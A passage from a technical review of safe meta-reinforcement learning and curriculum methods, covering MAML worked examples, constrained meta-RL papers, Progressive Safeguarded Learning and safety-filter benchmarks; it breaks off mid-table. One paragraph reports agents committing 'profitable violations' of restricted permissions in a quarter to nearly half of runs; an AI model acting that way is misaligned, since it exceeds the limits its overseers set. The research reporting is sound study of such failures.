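Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and α and β are step sizes. The outer step measures the loss at θᵢ but changes θ, so the algorithm has to compute how a change in θ, the starting point, would alter the result of the inner step.

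Take a model with a single parameter x and two tasks. The loss is 0.5(x − 0)² on task 1 and 2(x − 3)² on task 2, and α is 0.2. Joint training, which minimises the sum of the two losses, settles at 2.4. MAML minimises the sum after one inner step. That step takes x to 0.8x on task 1 and to 0.2x + 2.4 on task 2, so the sum is

0.32x² + 0.08(x − 3)²

which is smallest at x = 0.6.

| Starting point | Task 1 loss before | Task 2 loss before | Total before | Total after one step |
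| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4 (joint training) | 2.88 | 0.72 | 3.60 | 1.87 |
| 0.6 (MAML) | 0.18 | 11.52 | 11.70 | 0.58 |

Task 2 has a steep loss, so one step covers 80% of the distance to its best value, compared with only 20% for task 1. MAML therefore starts close to the best value for task 1, where learning is slow, and uses the update to move towards the best value for task 2.

First-order MAML needs less computation because it ignores how the starting point affects the inner step. In this example it settles at 1.5, and the total after one step is 0.90. The approximation often hurts performance less than it does here. On a standard image classification test, Finn and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy, and the network computation ran about a third faster.

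In reinforcement learning, the loss is the negative of the expected return, and the agent has to estimate the gradients from experience. It runs the starting policy on each task, updates it, and then runs the adapted policy to collect data for the outer step. In simulation, a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged robot learned to run at a new speed or in a new direction after one to three updates. Policies pretrained on all the tasks in the ordinary way adapted much more slowly, and sometimes did worse than policies that started from random parameters.

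### A good starting point can be a bad policy

In the example, before adaptation, MAML's starting point has more than three times the total loss of the joint starting point, and 16 times the loss on task 2. This high initial loss doesn't matter for image classification, where nobody has to use the network before it adapts. But a reinforcement learning agent can adapt only by acting, and it has to begin with its starting policy. For most of the robot tasks, each update took 20 episodes of 200 moves, so the robot made 4,000 moves with the starting policy before its first update.

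MAML doesn't limit what the agent does during those moves. Penalizing violations in the reward doesn't solve this, because the outer step counts only the adapted policy's return. If walking into the lava is the quickest way to find it, a starting policy that does so isn't penalized, provided the agent stays out afterwards. MAML also doesn't limit the policies between the first update and the last, each of which has to collect its own episodes.

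### Putting constraints inside the algorithm

The most direct response is to replace both of MAML's gradient steps with constrained ones. *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (Cho and Sun, 2023) does this with Constrained Policy Optimization. Among policies close to the current one whose predicted cost is within the budget, each update seeks the one with the largest predicted gain in return. If no such policy exists, the update lowers the cost as much as it can.

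The outer step is difficult because it requires calculating how the starting point affects the result of an update that is now the solution to an optimisation problem. Suppose the one-parameter model must keep x at or below 2 after adapting. From any start above −2, the usual step on task 2 would go past 2, so the constrained step stops at 2. Moving the start slightly then makes no difference to task 2, and the best start shifts from 0.6 to 0, the optimum for task 1. An algorithm that ignored the limit would keep moving the start towards task 2 for no benefit. Cho and Sun's update is a convex problem, which has no misleading local optima, and software can calculate how its solution changes with its inputs.

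The constraint limits the adapted policy's expected total cost. Because the update relies on a local approximation, it can exceed that limit, and the algorithm then has to shorten the step. Ni and Kamgarpour point out that Cho and Sun's guarantee applies to the policy at the end of adaptation and doesn't cover exploration during adaptation.

*Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Daaboul, Kuhm and colleagues, 2024) presents C-MAML, which builds on first-order MAML and also constrains the starting policy. Its outer step limits the cost of the adapted policies and, separately, the cost of the policy before adaptation, which is estimated by a safety critic trained across all the tasks. The limit on the starting policy directly addresses the weakness in MAML, but both limits apply to the average over tasks. With a limit of 5, a starting policy that has a cost of 0 on one of two tasks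 and 10 on the other is acceptable.

Daaboul and colleagues provide experimental evidence, not a proof. On 106 navigation tasks with a cost limit of 5, agents that started from C-MAML's policy kept their costs near the limit while adapting. Agents that started from ordinary MAML adapted faster but incurred higher costs. The limit on the starting policy made costs more consistent, but agents exceeded a cost of 5 on some tasks both with and without it.

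*A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gave the first proofs. It bounded the constraint violation averaged over a series of tasks, and showed that the bound improves when the tasks are more alike. As with C-MAML's averages, a low average does not rule out a serious violation on one unusual task.

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, require the starting policy to respect the budget on every task. They then use an update that keeps a safe policy safe, so every policy during adaptation is safe as well. With one constraint, the new probability of action a in state s is proportional to

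exp( f(s, a) + [A(s, a) − u·A_c(s, a)] / η )

where f is the network's existing score for the action. A and A_c measure how much more reward and cost the action brings than the policy's average, u is a price on cost, and η controls the size of the step. Suppose a policy chooses between a shortcut and a detour with equal probability. The shortcut has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 1, and the detour has −0.5 and −1. With η held at 1, the update raises the probability of the shortcut to 73% if u is 0 and lowers it to 27% if u is 1.

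Requiring strict safety weakens the guarantee on return. If the starting policy must meet the budget exactly on every task, Xu and Zhu can only guarantee a return close to that of the best policy under a tighter budget. If the starting policy may exceed the budget by a set amount, they can guarantee a return close to the true best, but the adapted policy may then exceed the budget too. In both cases, the gap in return grows as the tasks become more varied. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, the proof also assumes that the agent knows the test task. A new agent has to estimate A and A_c from experience, so its update may not be safe.

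Another option is to leave the learning unchanged and modify the policy's output. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) covers physical robots that face one task after another, with no separate practice phase. A mask over the learned policy reduces the probability of unsafe actions to "a sufficiently small value". The mask applies at all times, even before the first update, but the probability isn't zero, so the risk still adds up over many moves. A mask also needs a way to identify unsafe actions in a task the robot hasn't seen before, which is the same knowledge a shield gets from its model.

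### A guarantee for every policy on the test task

In January 2026, Ni and Kamgarpour proved a stronger result for agents that don't know which task they face. Their agent practises in a simulator, where violations do no harm:

1. It samples tasks until it has a limited set that comes close to almost any task it might meet.
2. It learns a near-optimal policy for each task in the set and records the expected reward and cost.
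3. It learns one further policy that stays within the budget on all of them, with a margin to spare.

On the real task, the agent starts with the safe policy from step 3. It then picks the policy from step 2 with the highest recorded reward as a candidate, and at the start of each episode it chooses at random which of the two to follow. If the average reward or cost differs too much from the prediction, the agent discards the candidate and tries the next one. Otherwise, it gradually follows the candidate more often.

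For example, suppose the budget is 1.5, the safe policy has an expected cost of 0.5, and the worst imaginable candidate has a cost of 100. Following the candidate in 1% of episodes keeps the expected cost just under 1.5 even in the worst case. As evidence in the candidate's favour builds up, the agent can follow it more often.

With high probability, every mixture the agent uses is within the budget. This guarantee covers expected cost, so one episode in a hundred could still be a disaster. It also assumes that the real task comes from the same distribution as the practice tasks, and that some single policy is safe on all of them with a margin. For example, if a car has to drive on the left in some tasks and on the right in others, and can't tell which task it is in, the only such policy might be to stay parked.

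High confidence also requires sampling a very large number of tasks. The probability that all the guarantees hold is at least 1 − 26δ − 9δ ln C, where C is the number of tasks needed to cover the distribution and δ is a setting of the algorithm. If C is 10, a δ of 0.001 gives a lower bound of about 95%. The algorithm begins by sampling (ln δ)²/δ² tasks, which is about 48 million for that δ. This is conceivable only in a fast simulator, although bounds of this kind are often pessimistic.

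The benefit is that the agent needs less experience on the real task. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the amount is proportional to

C / (ξ² ε² (1 − γ)⁵)

where ξ is the safety margin of the starting policy and ε is the acceptable shortfall in return. Without practice, the best comparable method has (1 − γ)⁶ in place of (1 − γ)⁵ and replaces C with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. On a 7 × 7 grid with four moves, that factor is 9,604. Practice therefore helps a lot when the tasks are similar and C is small. When they vary independently in many ways, C can grow so large that practice offers little benefit.

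Ni and Kamgarpour also proved a matching lower bound. For some distributions of tasks, no algorithm can find a safe, near-optimal policy with substantially less experience, even if it can test any action in any state. Halving the safety margin at least quadruples the experience required. Better meta-learning can't remove this requirement without further assumptions about the tasks.

They tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid where the chance of a random move varied between tasks. With little randomness, the best policy takes a short route between two dangerous columns, and with more randomness it goes around the edge. On 10 test tasks, their agent and three others all stayed within the budget. Their agent lost about half as much reward while learning as the best of the others. All four started from the same safe policy, which was easy to find because a policy that is safe on the most random grid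 is safe on all of them. In a harder problem, finding a safe starting policy might take most of the effort.

### Safety when the agent isn't sure which task it is in

In September 2026, Li and colleagues at MIT (not the group that studied noisy labels) replaced the limit on expected cost with the probability of never violating the constraint. They calculate this probability from the agent's physical state and its belief about the task, which they together call the information state.

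Suppose an agent reaches a fork and must go on. Lava covers one of the two paths, and the agent gives each an equal chance. A third path climbs a hill from which the agent can see the lava, and then leads back to the fork. Choosing left or right now gives a 50% chance of staying safe. Climbing the hill first gives 100%, because whatever the agent sees, a safe path will be available and it will know which one. In general, the safety value of an action in a safe state is

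Q(s, a) = Σ P(o | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum is over what the agent might observe next, and s′ includes its updated belief. A safety filter based on these values would block both paths at the fork until the agent had looked. A filter that considered only the agent's position couldn't do this, since the agent stands at the same fork before and after the climb.

The practical version differs from the theory in two ways. It uses a neural network to summarise the agent's experience instead of an exact belief, so the proofs don't carry over. It also discounts the future to make learning stable, which is equivalent to assuming that the episode might end after any move. Suppose an action leads to a certain violation 50 moves later. Its true safety value is 0, but its discounted value is 0.995 with a discount of 0.9 per move, and 0.39 with a discount of 0.99. With the 0.9 discount, a filter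 that accepted anything above 0.99 would allow the action.

Li and colleagues trained a second policy solely for safety, which takes over when the filter rejects an action. They tested the method on two benchmarks in which the simulated cheetah had a speed limit. In one, it had to run forwards or backwards. In the other, it had to match a target speed between 0 and 3, with a limit of 1.5, and the test included 30 targets. Averaged over three training runs, violations on the test tasks were close to zero and returns were competitive. A standard meta-learning method often broke the limit, and adding a budget on expected cost reduced the violations, but not to near zero.

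In each benchmark, only the reward changed between tasks. The robot's dynamics and the speed limit stayed the same, so the agent's belief about the task had no effect on which actions were safe. The results show that the learned filter works, but they hardly test the idea that safety depends on belief. Li and colleagues also left out the methods of Khattar et al., Cho et al. and Xu et al. because they couldn't get satisfactory results from them with the same amount of experience.

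### Learning without changing any parameters

In in-context reinforcement learning, an agent adapts to a new task while its parameters stay fixed. It takes the record of all its earlier episodes on the task as an input, and training on many tasks teaches it to use that record. An agent that hit an obstacle in its second episode can avoid that spot in its third because the collision is in the record. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents SCARED, the first in-context method with a limit on cost.

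SCARED trains the agent to maximise its total return over a series of episodes while keeping the expected cost of each one within a budget. It penalises only the cost above the budget, using a single penalty weight that it raises or lowers according to the worst episode. With a budget of 5, if one episode has a cost of 9 and another has a cost of 1, the agent is penalised for an excess of 4, whereas the two would cancel out if savings counted. The agent also receives its remaining budget as an input, so a user can make it bolder or more cautious without retraining.

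Moeini and colleagues proved that if training converges, it converges to a policy with the highest return among those that meet the budget. The proof assumes that such a policy exists and that penalties on cost can enforce the budget without any loss of return. It doesn't guarantee that training will converge, or that the agent will stay within the budget on tasks unlike those in training.

Their experiments covered unfamiliar tasks. In one, the agent had to find a goal on a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles while observing only its own position. The goal and obstacles were mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edge in the test. Over successive episodes on a new grid, returns rose and costs fell, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. The same happened with simulated robots. MAML with a penalty for cost failed to become both safe and effective. Xu and Zhu's method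 earned higher returns on speed-control tasks but didn't reduce violations, even though the tasks came from its training range. Errors in estimating costs are a likely reason, since their proof assumes a known task.

The agent can't see the obstacles, so it finds them by stepping on them. A budget of between 1 and 10 collisions per episode allows for that. If a single collision would destroy the robot, the agent would have no chance to use what it learned from it.

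### What each method needs from the agent

Daaboul and colleagues call C-MAML agnostic because it works with different safe learning algorithms in the inner step. Those algorithms all have to update the parameters of a policy by gradient descent, so C-MAML is agnostic in the same sense as MAML. None of these methods can be attached from outside to an arbitrary learning agent, but they differ in how much access they need:

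| Method | Access needed on a new task | Other restrictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cho and Sun; Daaboul and colleagues | Parameters and gradients | A policy that outputs action probabilities |
| Xu and Zhu | Action scores, and estimates of reward and cost for each action | A policy that converts scores into probabilities |
| Masking | Action probabilities | A way to identify unsafe actions |
| Ni and Kamgarpour | Only the ability to run stored policies | Replaces the agent's own learning |
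| Li and colleagues | The proposed action and the record of experience | A filter trained together with one agent |
| Moeini and colleagues | None beyond running the network | A network trained from the start to use long records |

Ni and Kamgarpour's test phase treats its policies as black boxes, so they could be tables, networks or hand-written programs. But it also controls which policy runs and when to switch, which leaves no role for a separate learning algorithm. A user can set Moeini and colleagues' budget like an external control, without knowing anything about the network. But the agent stays within the budget only because it was trained to, and the same budget would have no effect on another agent.

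Access to parameters can also make a filter unnecessary. *SafeAdapt* (2026) calculates a region of parameter values in which every policy chooses safe actions in the states that matter. Updates that stay in the region can't make the agent unsafe on the original task, so no filter has to check its actions while it runs. The region is defined for one network's parameters and doesn't apply to any other network.

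Learning safety separately from the task brings a method closer to an independent safeguard. *MESA* (2021) learns a safety critic and a recovery policy from recorded data on many tasks, without reference to the agent's later task. In a maze with gaps in new places, the critic adapted much faster than one trained on all the mazes at once. Different task policies could start with the same critic, but *MESA* then keeps updating the critic to match the policy it supervises.

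The shield can also be the part that adapts. In *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* (2025), the shield infers hidden properties of the environment while the agent is running. The guarantee is probabilistic because the inference can be wrong. Since the shield holds the knowledge that has to change from one environment to the next, a different agent could use that knowledge too.

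## Training through a sequence of safeguards

Progressive Safeguarded Learning moves from strict safety rules to rules with exceptions, while the task can stay the same. Omi and colleagues compare this to parents letting their children take on riskier activities as they grow up. In each new memory state of the machine, the agent starts with what it learned in earlier states. They call the method meta-learning, but unlike MAML, it doesn't search for a starting point that adapts quickly.

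### The procedure

In the Minecraft-like grid, the rules loosen as training goes on:

| Safeguard | Lava | Creepers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two basic machines, one for each danger | Always forbidden | Always forbidden |
| Safeguard 1 | Forbidden with or without wood | Forbidden with or without wood |
| Safeguard 2 | Allowed after taking wood to the workbench | Forbidden |
| Safeguard 3 | Allowed after taking wood to the workbench | Allowed after taking wood and iron to the smithing table |

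Safeguard 1 adds a memory state for having wood without permitting anything new, so the agent can learn that wood alone doesn't make lava safe. Safeguard 2 then makes wood part of an exception.

Training under each safeguard works like this:

1. The program loads the state machine. For each memory state, it imports parameters from earlier training or creates new ones.
2. After each move, the machine reads the labels and updates its memory state.
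3. If the machine has never been in that memory state before, the program moves the state's parameters towards those of its parent, the memory state that leads to it.
4. The agent chooses an action using the parameters for the current memory state.
5. The program stores the result with other experience from that memory state, draws a random batch from this store, and uses the batch to update the same parameters.

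Each memory state has its own parameters and store of experience. Step 3, which happens once for each memory state, is the only link between them, and it works only within a single machine. Omi and colleagues don't explain how Safeguard 1 should combine what the agent learned about lava under one basic machine with what it learned about creepers under the other.

Training introduces the next safeguard once the agent's expected return from the starting state stops changing. Omi and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent can follow the current rule. But the return can also stop changing when the agent has learned an unsafe policy, as in the ledge example with a small penalty. Counting recent violations would be a more direct test. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) uses a similar approach for self-driving cars changing lanes. A teacher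 steps in when the current safety cost is too high and gives the learner more freedom as the learner's recent safety record improves.

### How a memory state inherits caution

When the problem is small enough for a table, the first estimate for action a in environment state s and a new memory state q is

Q(s, q, a) = (1/k) × [Q(s, q₁, a) + Γ Q(s, q₂, a) + … + Γᵏ⁻¹ Q(s, qₖ, a)]

where q₁ is the parent of q, q₂ is the parent of q₁, and so on back through k ancestors. The transfer factor Γ is above 0 and at most 1, and it gives less weight to more distant ancestors.

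In the lava rule, the parent of Bridge is Wood, and the parent of Wood is No wood. Suppose the agent's estimate for moving from Start into the lava is −8 in Wood and −4 in No wood. With a transfer factor of 0.5, the estimate in Bridge starts at

(−8 + 0.5 × −4) / 2 = −5

The rule now allows the move, but the agent still rates it as dangerous. Take an agent that uses Boltzmann exploration and has a learning rate of 0.5. Suppose its estimates for the other three moves stay at 0, and each safe crossing pulls the estimate for the lava move towards 0.9. Its behaviour at Start then changes as follows:

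| Safe crossings so far | Estimate for the lava move | Chance of choosing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −5 | 0.2% |
| 1 | −2.05 | 4% |
| 2 | −0.58 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.16 | 28% |

Because of inheritance, the agent tries the newly permitted move rarely at first, and more often as the crossings go well. Without inheritance, it would have had a 25% chance of trying the move from the beginning.

The agent can also inherit too much caution. If the penalty were ten times as large, the ancestors' estimates might be −80 and −40, and the new estimate would be −50. A Boltzmann agent would then almost never try the bridge, while an epsilon-greedy agent would still try it occasionally through its random moves. A good transfer factor therefore depends on the size of the penalty and on how the agent explores.

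When Γ is below 1, the weights add up to less than 1, so the formula doesn't give a true average. If both ancestors had estimates of −8, the new estimate would be −6. With four ancestors at −8, it would be −3.75, so including earlier ancestors makes the agent less cautious even when all the estimates agree.

A table also transfers caution only for places the agent has been. On the six-square grid, the workbench is on B, so an agent carrying wood gets its bridge as soon as it reaches B. Unless it broke the rule to reach B, it has never stood there in an earlier memory state, so it inherits no caution about moving south from B into the lava. This is harmless here because the agent has a bridge. If the new memory state still prohibited lava, the agent would have to learn about that move by making it.

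For neural networks, the program applies the transfer to the parameters:

θ_new ← θ_new + Γ (θ_parent − θ_new)

Setting Γ to 1 copies the parent's parameters exactly. Setting it to 0.5 gives parameters halfway between the new state's original ones and the parent's, but the resulting network doesn't necessarily behave halfway between the two. For example, if a network's output is the product of two parameters, a parent with parameters 2 and −4 outputs −8. A new network that starts with 0 and 0 would move to 1 and −2 and output −2, which carries over only a quarter of the parent's caution.

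The copied parameters also contain everything else the agent has learned. For example, if an agent earns a reward for picking up a shield, the policy it inherits afterward may send it back to where the shield was.

### Results on the grid and in ViZDoom

Omi and colleagues compared their method with three others:

- ordinary reinforcement learning, without a safeguard
- intrinsic fear, a 2016 method that also penalises states the agent passes through shortly before an unsafe one
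- a "zero-shot" version that used only the final safeguard, without the earlier rules or any transfer

Omi and colleagues ran the experiment 10 times on the grid, where 5% of moves went in a random direction. Their method had about the same return as ordinary reinforcement learning, with far fewer violations. The zero-shot agent had more violations than their method and a lower return, because it didn't explore the most rewarding areas. Intrinsic fear also had a low return. Ordinary reinforcement learning and intrinsic fear had orders of magnitude more violations, so Omi and colleagues left them off the chart.

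The zero-shot agent did worse even though its rule allowed everything that the other agent's final rule did. This is probably because an agent with separate estimates for each memory state has to learn the same danger repeatedly. On the six-square grid, a table-based agent without inheritance has to enter the lava from Start once without wood and once with it before it has a low estimate in both memory states, whereas an agent with inheritance can learn this from one mistake.

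But the comparison changes both the sequence of rules and the transfer between memory states. An agent could start with the final safeguard and still inherit caution as it reached each new memory state. Omi and colleagues didn't test this combination or the sequence without inheritance, so their results don't show which part of the method helps.

In ViZDoom, the agent saw only the game's first-person colour images and learned with APPO, the fast variant of PPO. The final rule allowed the agent to enter lava only after it had picked up a shield, and to open the door to an enemy only after it had both a shield and a weapon. The agent earned rewards for picking up items and damaging the enemy. Over 10 runs, the progressive method matched the reward of ordinary APPO and had the fewest violations among the four methods. Omi and colleagues report similar results on other ViZDoom and grid maps.

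Most of these results appear only as curves, with no table of final returns or violation counts, so it's hard to tell how large the improvements were. The paper also doesn't specify which rule was used to count violations, which matters because crossing lava with a bridge breaks the basic rule but not Safeguard 3.

### Loosening a rule or tightening it

Inheritance carries over whatever the agent has learned, so the order of the rules matters. The agent starts out too cautious when a rule loosens and too bold when it tightens. Suppose a rule allows lava until the agent picks up dynamite. The agent has learned that the shortcut through lava is worth 0.9, and the memory state for carrying dynamite inherits that estimate. If its other estimates are 0, a Boltzmann agent with dynamite will choose the lava 45% of the time, compared with 25% if it had inherited nothing.

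Omi and colleagues' language-model experiment tightens its rule. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to read short Python programs that accept network connections and to answer 1 if a program is safe to deploy and 0 if it isn't. A judge with written instructions gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and −10 for a wrong one. The instructions changed twice during training, and each version came with worked examples. These are the correct verdicts on three of the programs in those examples:

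| Instructions | Port 3137, any address | Port 8080, any address | Port 8080, one specific address |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: everything is safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 2: the port must be 8080 | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| 3: the program must also not accept connections on every address | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

At first, GPT-2 earns 10 for approving a program that accepts connections on every address, a weakness the final instructions require it to catch. If the three programs were equally common, a model that always answered "safe" would average 10 under the first instructions, 3.3 under the second and −3.3 under the third, so it would have to unlearn approvals that the first instructions allowed.

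GPT-2 still did better when the instructions changed gradually, and never earned a meaningful reward when trained on the final instructions alone. Omi and colleagues show this with a single curve of mean reward and don't give the number of runs. They also didn't count violations, and wrong answers during training did no harm. This experiment tests whether easier standards help a model learn a hard one, while the other two test whether caution carries over to a more permissive rule.

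*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) explains why gradual tightening can help. In its setting, an agent gets no reward unless its total cost for the episode is within a budget. For example, an agent might move through a tree by turning left or right 12 times, with only the path that always turns left within the final budget. An agent that starts by choosing at random finds this path once in 4,096 attempts on average, so it gets almost no information about what to improve. With 24 turns, the chance falls to about one in 17 million.

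The method relaxes the budget until about half of the agent's attempts succeed. In the tree, this first rewards every path that begins with a left turn, so the agent learns that turn. The budget then tightens, and the agent learns the next turn. It has been proved that the number of attempts this requires grows roughly with the cube of the tree's depth, whereas training on the final budget alone requires a number that doubles with each extra turn.

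The method also beat training on the final budget alone in a grid where that budget required the agent to avoid lava completely. Early in training, though, the agent could still receive its full reward for reaching the goal through lava. Tzannetos and colleagues measured the agent's return under the final budget, not how often it entered lava during training. For a physical robot, such early violations could be the main problem. The researchers also trained a language model to solve short maths problems within a strict length limit, where a violation meant only a few extra words. With gradual tightening, the model answered 72% to 74% of problems correctly within the limit, compared with 61% or 62% when it trained on the final limit from the start.

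Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2023), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also found that training under relaxed constraints led to higher returns in deployment than training only under the strict ones.

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) is the closest test of the opposite order. The agent starts with a safety budget below the intended one, and the budget rises during training. The agent observes how much of its budget is left, much as it observes the memory state in Omi and colleagues' method. In one version, an automatic controller lowers the budget again if costs rise too far above it. On a simulated pendulum that has to swing upright without entering a forbidden range of angles, this led to fewer episodes with violations than the same algorithm with a fixed budget.

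Sootla and colleagues also used a simple schedule on harder robot tasks from Safety Gym, raising the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Returns were about the same as with a fixed budget, and the agent generally incurred less safety cost during training. Learning was slower, because the agent in effect has to learn a series of safe policies instead of one. There was still an initial burst of violations. A stricter starting budget made it smaller, but they saw no way to remove it without assuming more about the environment.

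A strict start can also backfire. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) studies algorithms that adjust the penalty automatically to meet a budget. When the first policy is far over the budget, enforcing the limit at once changes the penalty abruptly, which can make it overshoot and cause spikes in cost. The paper proposes allowing some violations early on and gradually shrinking the margin. So even for reducing violations during training, no order is best for every learning algorithm. These studies also change a number, whereas Omi and colleagues change which sequences of events the rule forbids.

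### A curriculum with a warm start

Progressive Safeguarded Learning fits the usual description of a curriculum better than that of meta-learning. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) lists three components of a curriculum: creating practice tasks, ordering them, and carrying knowledge from one to the next. In Omi and colleagues' method, a person creates and orders the tasks by writing the safeguards in sequence, and inheritance carries knowledge between tasks.

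Omi and colleagues' algorithm has no equivalent of MAML's outer step, so a warm start helps only as much as the previous task happens to resemble the next one. In the earlier example with a single parameter, task 1 is best at 0 and task 2 at 3. With full copying, an agent that has mastered task 1 begins task 2 at 0 and has a loss of 0.72 after one update. In the reverse order, it begins task 1 at 3 and has a loss of 2.88 after one update. MAML's starting point of 0.6 leads to lower losses on both tasks, 0.46 on task 2 and 0.12 on task 1, because the outer step optimizes the starting point for the loss after the next update.

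The transfer also requires access to an agent's parameters, which limits the agents that can use the method. A designer without that access could still train an agent through the same sequence of rules, with the memory state included in its observations. Whether the agent's caution carried over to a new memory state would then depend on how its own network generalised.

No replication or later version of the method seems to have appeared since October 2024, and the code the paper mentions doesn't seem to be public. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to train agents through a sequence of safety rules written as state machines. *HASARD* (2025), a set of safety tests built on ViZDoom, notes that research combining curricula with safe reinforcement learning "remains sparse". In one of its games, training on easier levels first raised the reward from 6.65 to 18.82, but also raised the cost (the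 measure of unsafe behavior) from 3.89 to 4.90.

Most related work keeps the safety rule fixed and changes another part of training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, an automatic instructor rescues the agent from dangerous situations and learns which kind of rescue to use at each stage. *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* (Toonen and Simão, 2025) changes the environment in small steps, so the agent can practise in safer versions before it reaches the real one.

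Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025) change the agent's goal in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They found that an ordinary curriculum can make training more dangerous. In one maze, a hazard lies between the agent and its final goal. A standard method moves the practice goals steadily closer to the final one, which puts some of them inside the hazard. The agent must then enter the hazard or fail the task.

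The method starts with goals that the agent can reach at low cost, then favours goals that bring high rewards, and only then moves to the final goals. In three simulated environments, it had the fewest violations during training among the methods that learned to reach the final goals safely. In a box-pushing task, several runs without the initial safety phase ended with unsafe policies.

More recent evidence suggests that caution can carry over between tasks without making the agent too timid. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) compares an agent that had safety training on one kind of task with an agent trained only to do the work. On a different kind of task, with restricted permissions, the safety-trained agent committed profitable violations in 27.4% of 62 matched runs, compared with 45.2% for the other agent. With broader permissions, it also completed more real work. Omi and colleagues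 want a loosened rule to achieve both fewer violations and more work, although the safety-trained agent still committed violations in more than a quarter of its restricted runs.

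## Tests of one safeguard with different learning algorithms

A test of whether a safeguard works with different agents has to change only the agent and keep the rule, the labels and the environment the same. Omi and colleagues used different rules and a different kind of agent in each of their three experiments (the grid, ViZDoom and the Python-checking task), so the results show that people can reuse the method, not that one safeguard works with several agents. Abel and colleagues did attach one rule to two learners in their Taxi experiment, but they measured learning speed.

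A fair test also compares each agent with the same agent without the safeguard. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate published comparisons with the original code and found several that favoured the safe method:

- Only the safe agents started from a narrower, easier range of positions.
- The ordinary agents had to learn how to carry on after a crash, which in reality would have ended the run.
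- Researchers tuned the settings of their own method and left the ordinary agent's settings alone.

When Hamilton and colleagues corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Many papers also reported only one training run, although luck has a large effect on how well an agent learns.

### One safe set and five algorithms

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to meeting this standard. In its main experiment, a simulated drone moves in a vertical plane and has to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The researchers computed a set of states from which the drone can always stay within its limits, and used the same set to protect five agents. DQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning) and a discrete version of PPO choose from a fixed list of actions, while PPO, TD3 and SAC choose from a continuous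 range. The researchers trained each agent ten times.

The experiment covers three ways of handling unsafe actions:

- Replacement substitutes a random safe action or the action of a fixed fallback controller.
- Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one.
- Masking lets the agent choose only safe actions. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the agent's whole range to fit the safe range. If the range is −1 to 1 and only −0.2 to 0.2 is safe, a choice of 0.5 becomes 0.1.

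All the protected agents stayed safe. Without protection, the three continuous agents had violation rates of 94% to 96% even after training, while discrete PPO had 0%. The safety result holds across agents because the check uses only the state and the proposed action.

The effect on performance varied much more. These are the average rewards after training, where closer to 0 is better, with the share of actions that the safeguard changed in brackets:

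| Agent | Random safe action | Closest safe action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.20 (52%) |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) |

The safeguard greatly improved the scores of the continuous agents, which were between −0.86 and −0.90 without it. Discrete PPO scored −0.11 without it and gained nothing from it. Masking gave TD3 its best result, −0.16, but left continuous PPO at −0.43, lower than with either method in the table. Using the fallback controller instead of a random safe action raised continuous PPO from −0.39 to −0.27 but lowered discrete PPO from −0.13 to −0.34. PPO's standard deviations were mostly around 0.1, so some of these rankings could be due to chance.

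Projection changes so many actions partly because the closest safe action lies on the edge of the safe range. After taking that action, the drone usually has fewer safe actions at the next step, and a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave it with hardly any.

The rule in this benchmark only requires the drone to stay within fixed limits. This rule needs no labels and no record of past events, so the benchmark doesn't test a rule like "no lava until you have built a bridge".

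Few studies have attached one safety layer to several robots or controllers. Lin and colleagues' collision filter worked with several controllers, but only on one robot. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents control one of three machines (a pendulum, a pole on a cart or a quadrotor) and choose how long to wait before the next control signal. Disabling the safety override and its penalty shortened the average wait by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, depending on the machine. The machines have different dynamics, so this is again evidence about reusing a method.

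### Repeated overrides and reliance on the filter

An agent trained without a filter may keep proposing unsafe actions after someone adds one. The filter then overrides it repeatedly, and the machine can start to oscillate. Oh et al. call this "chattering" and cite earlier observations of it in control systems.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested a safety filter on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. The drone's permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure, so following the path perfectly would take it out of bounds. The filter predicted the drone's motion 20 steps ahead and made the smallest correction that kept it within its limits. In some versions, the filter was also on during training. In those versions, each episode began in a state that the filter could keep safe, and the agent lost reward in proportion to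 the squared size of each correction.

All the agents used PPO, and the highest possible return was 250. "Jerkiness" is a measure of how abruptly the control signals changed while the filter was on:

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Jerkiness | Training steps in violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
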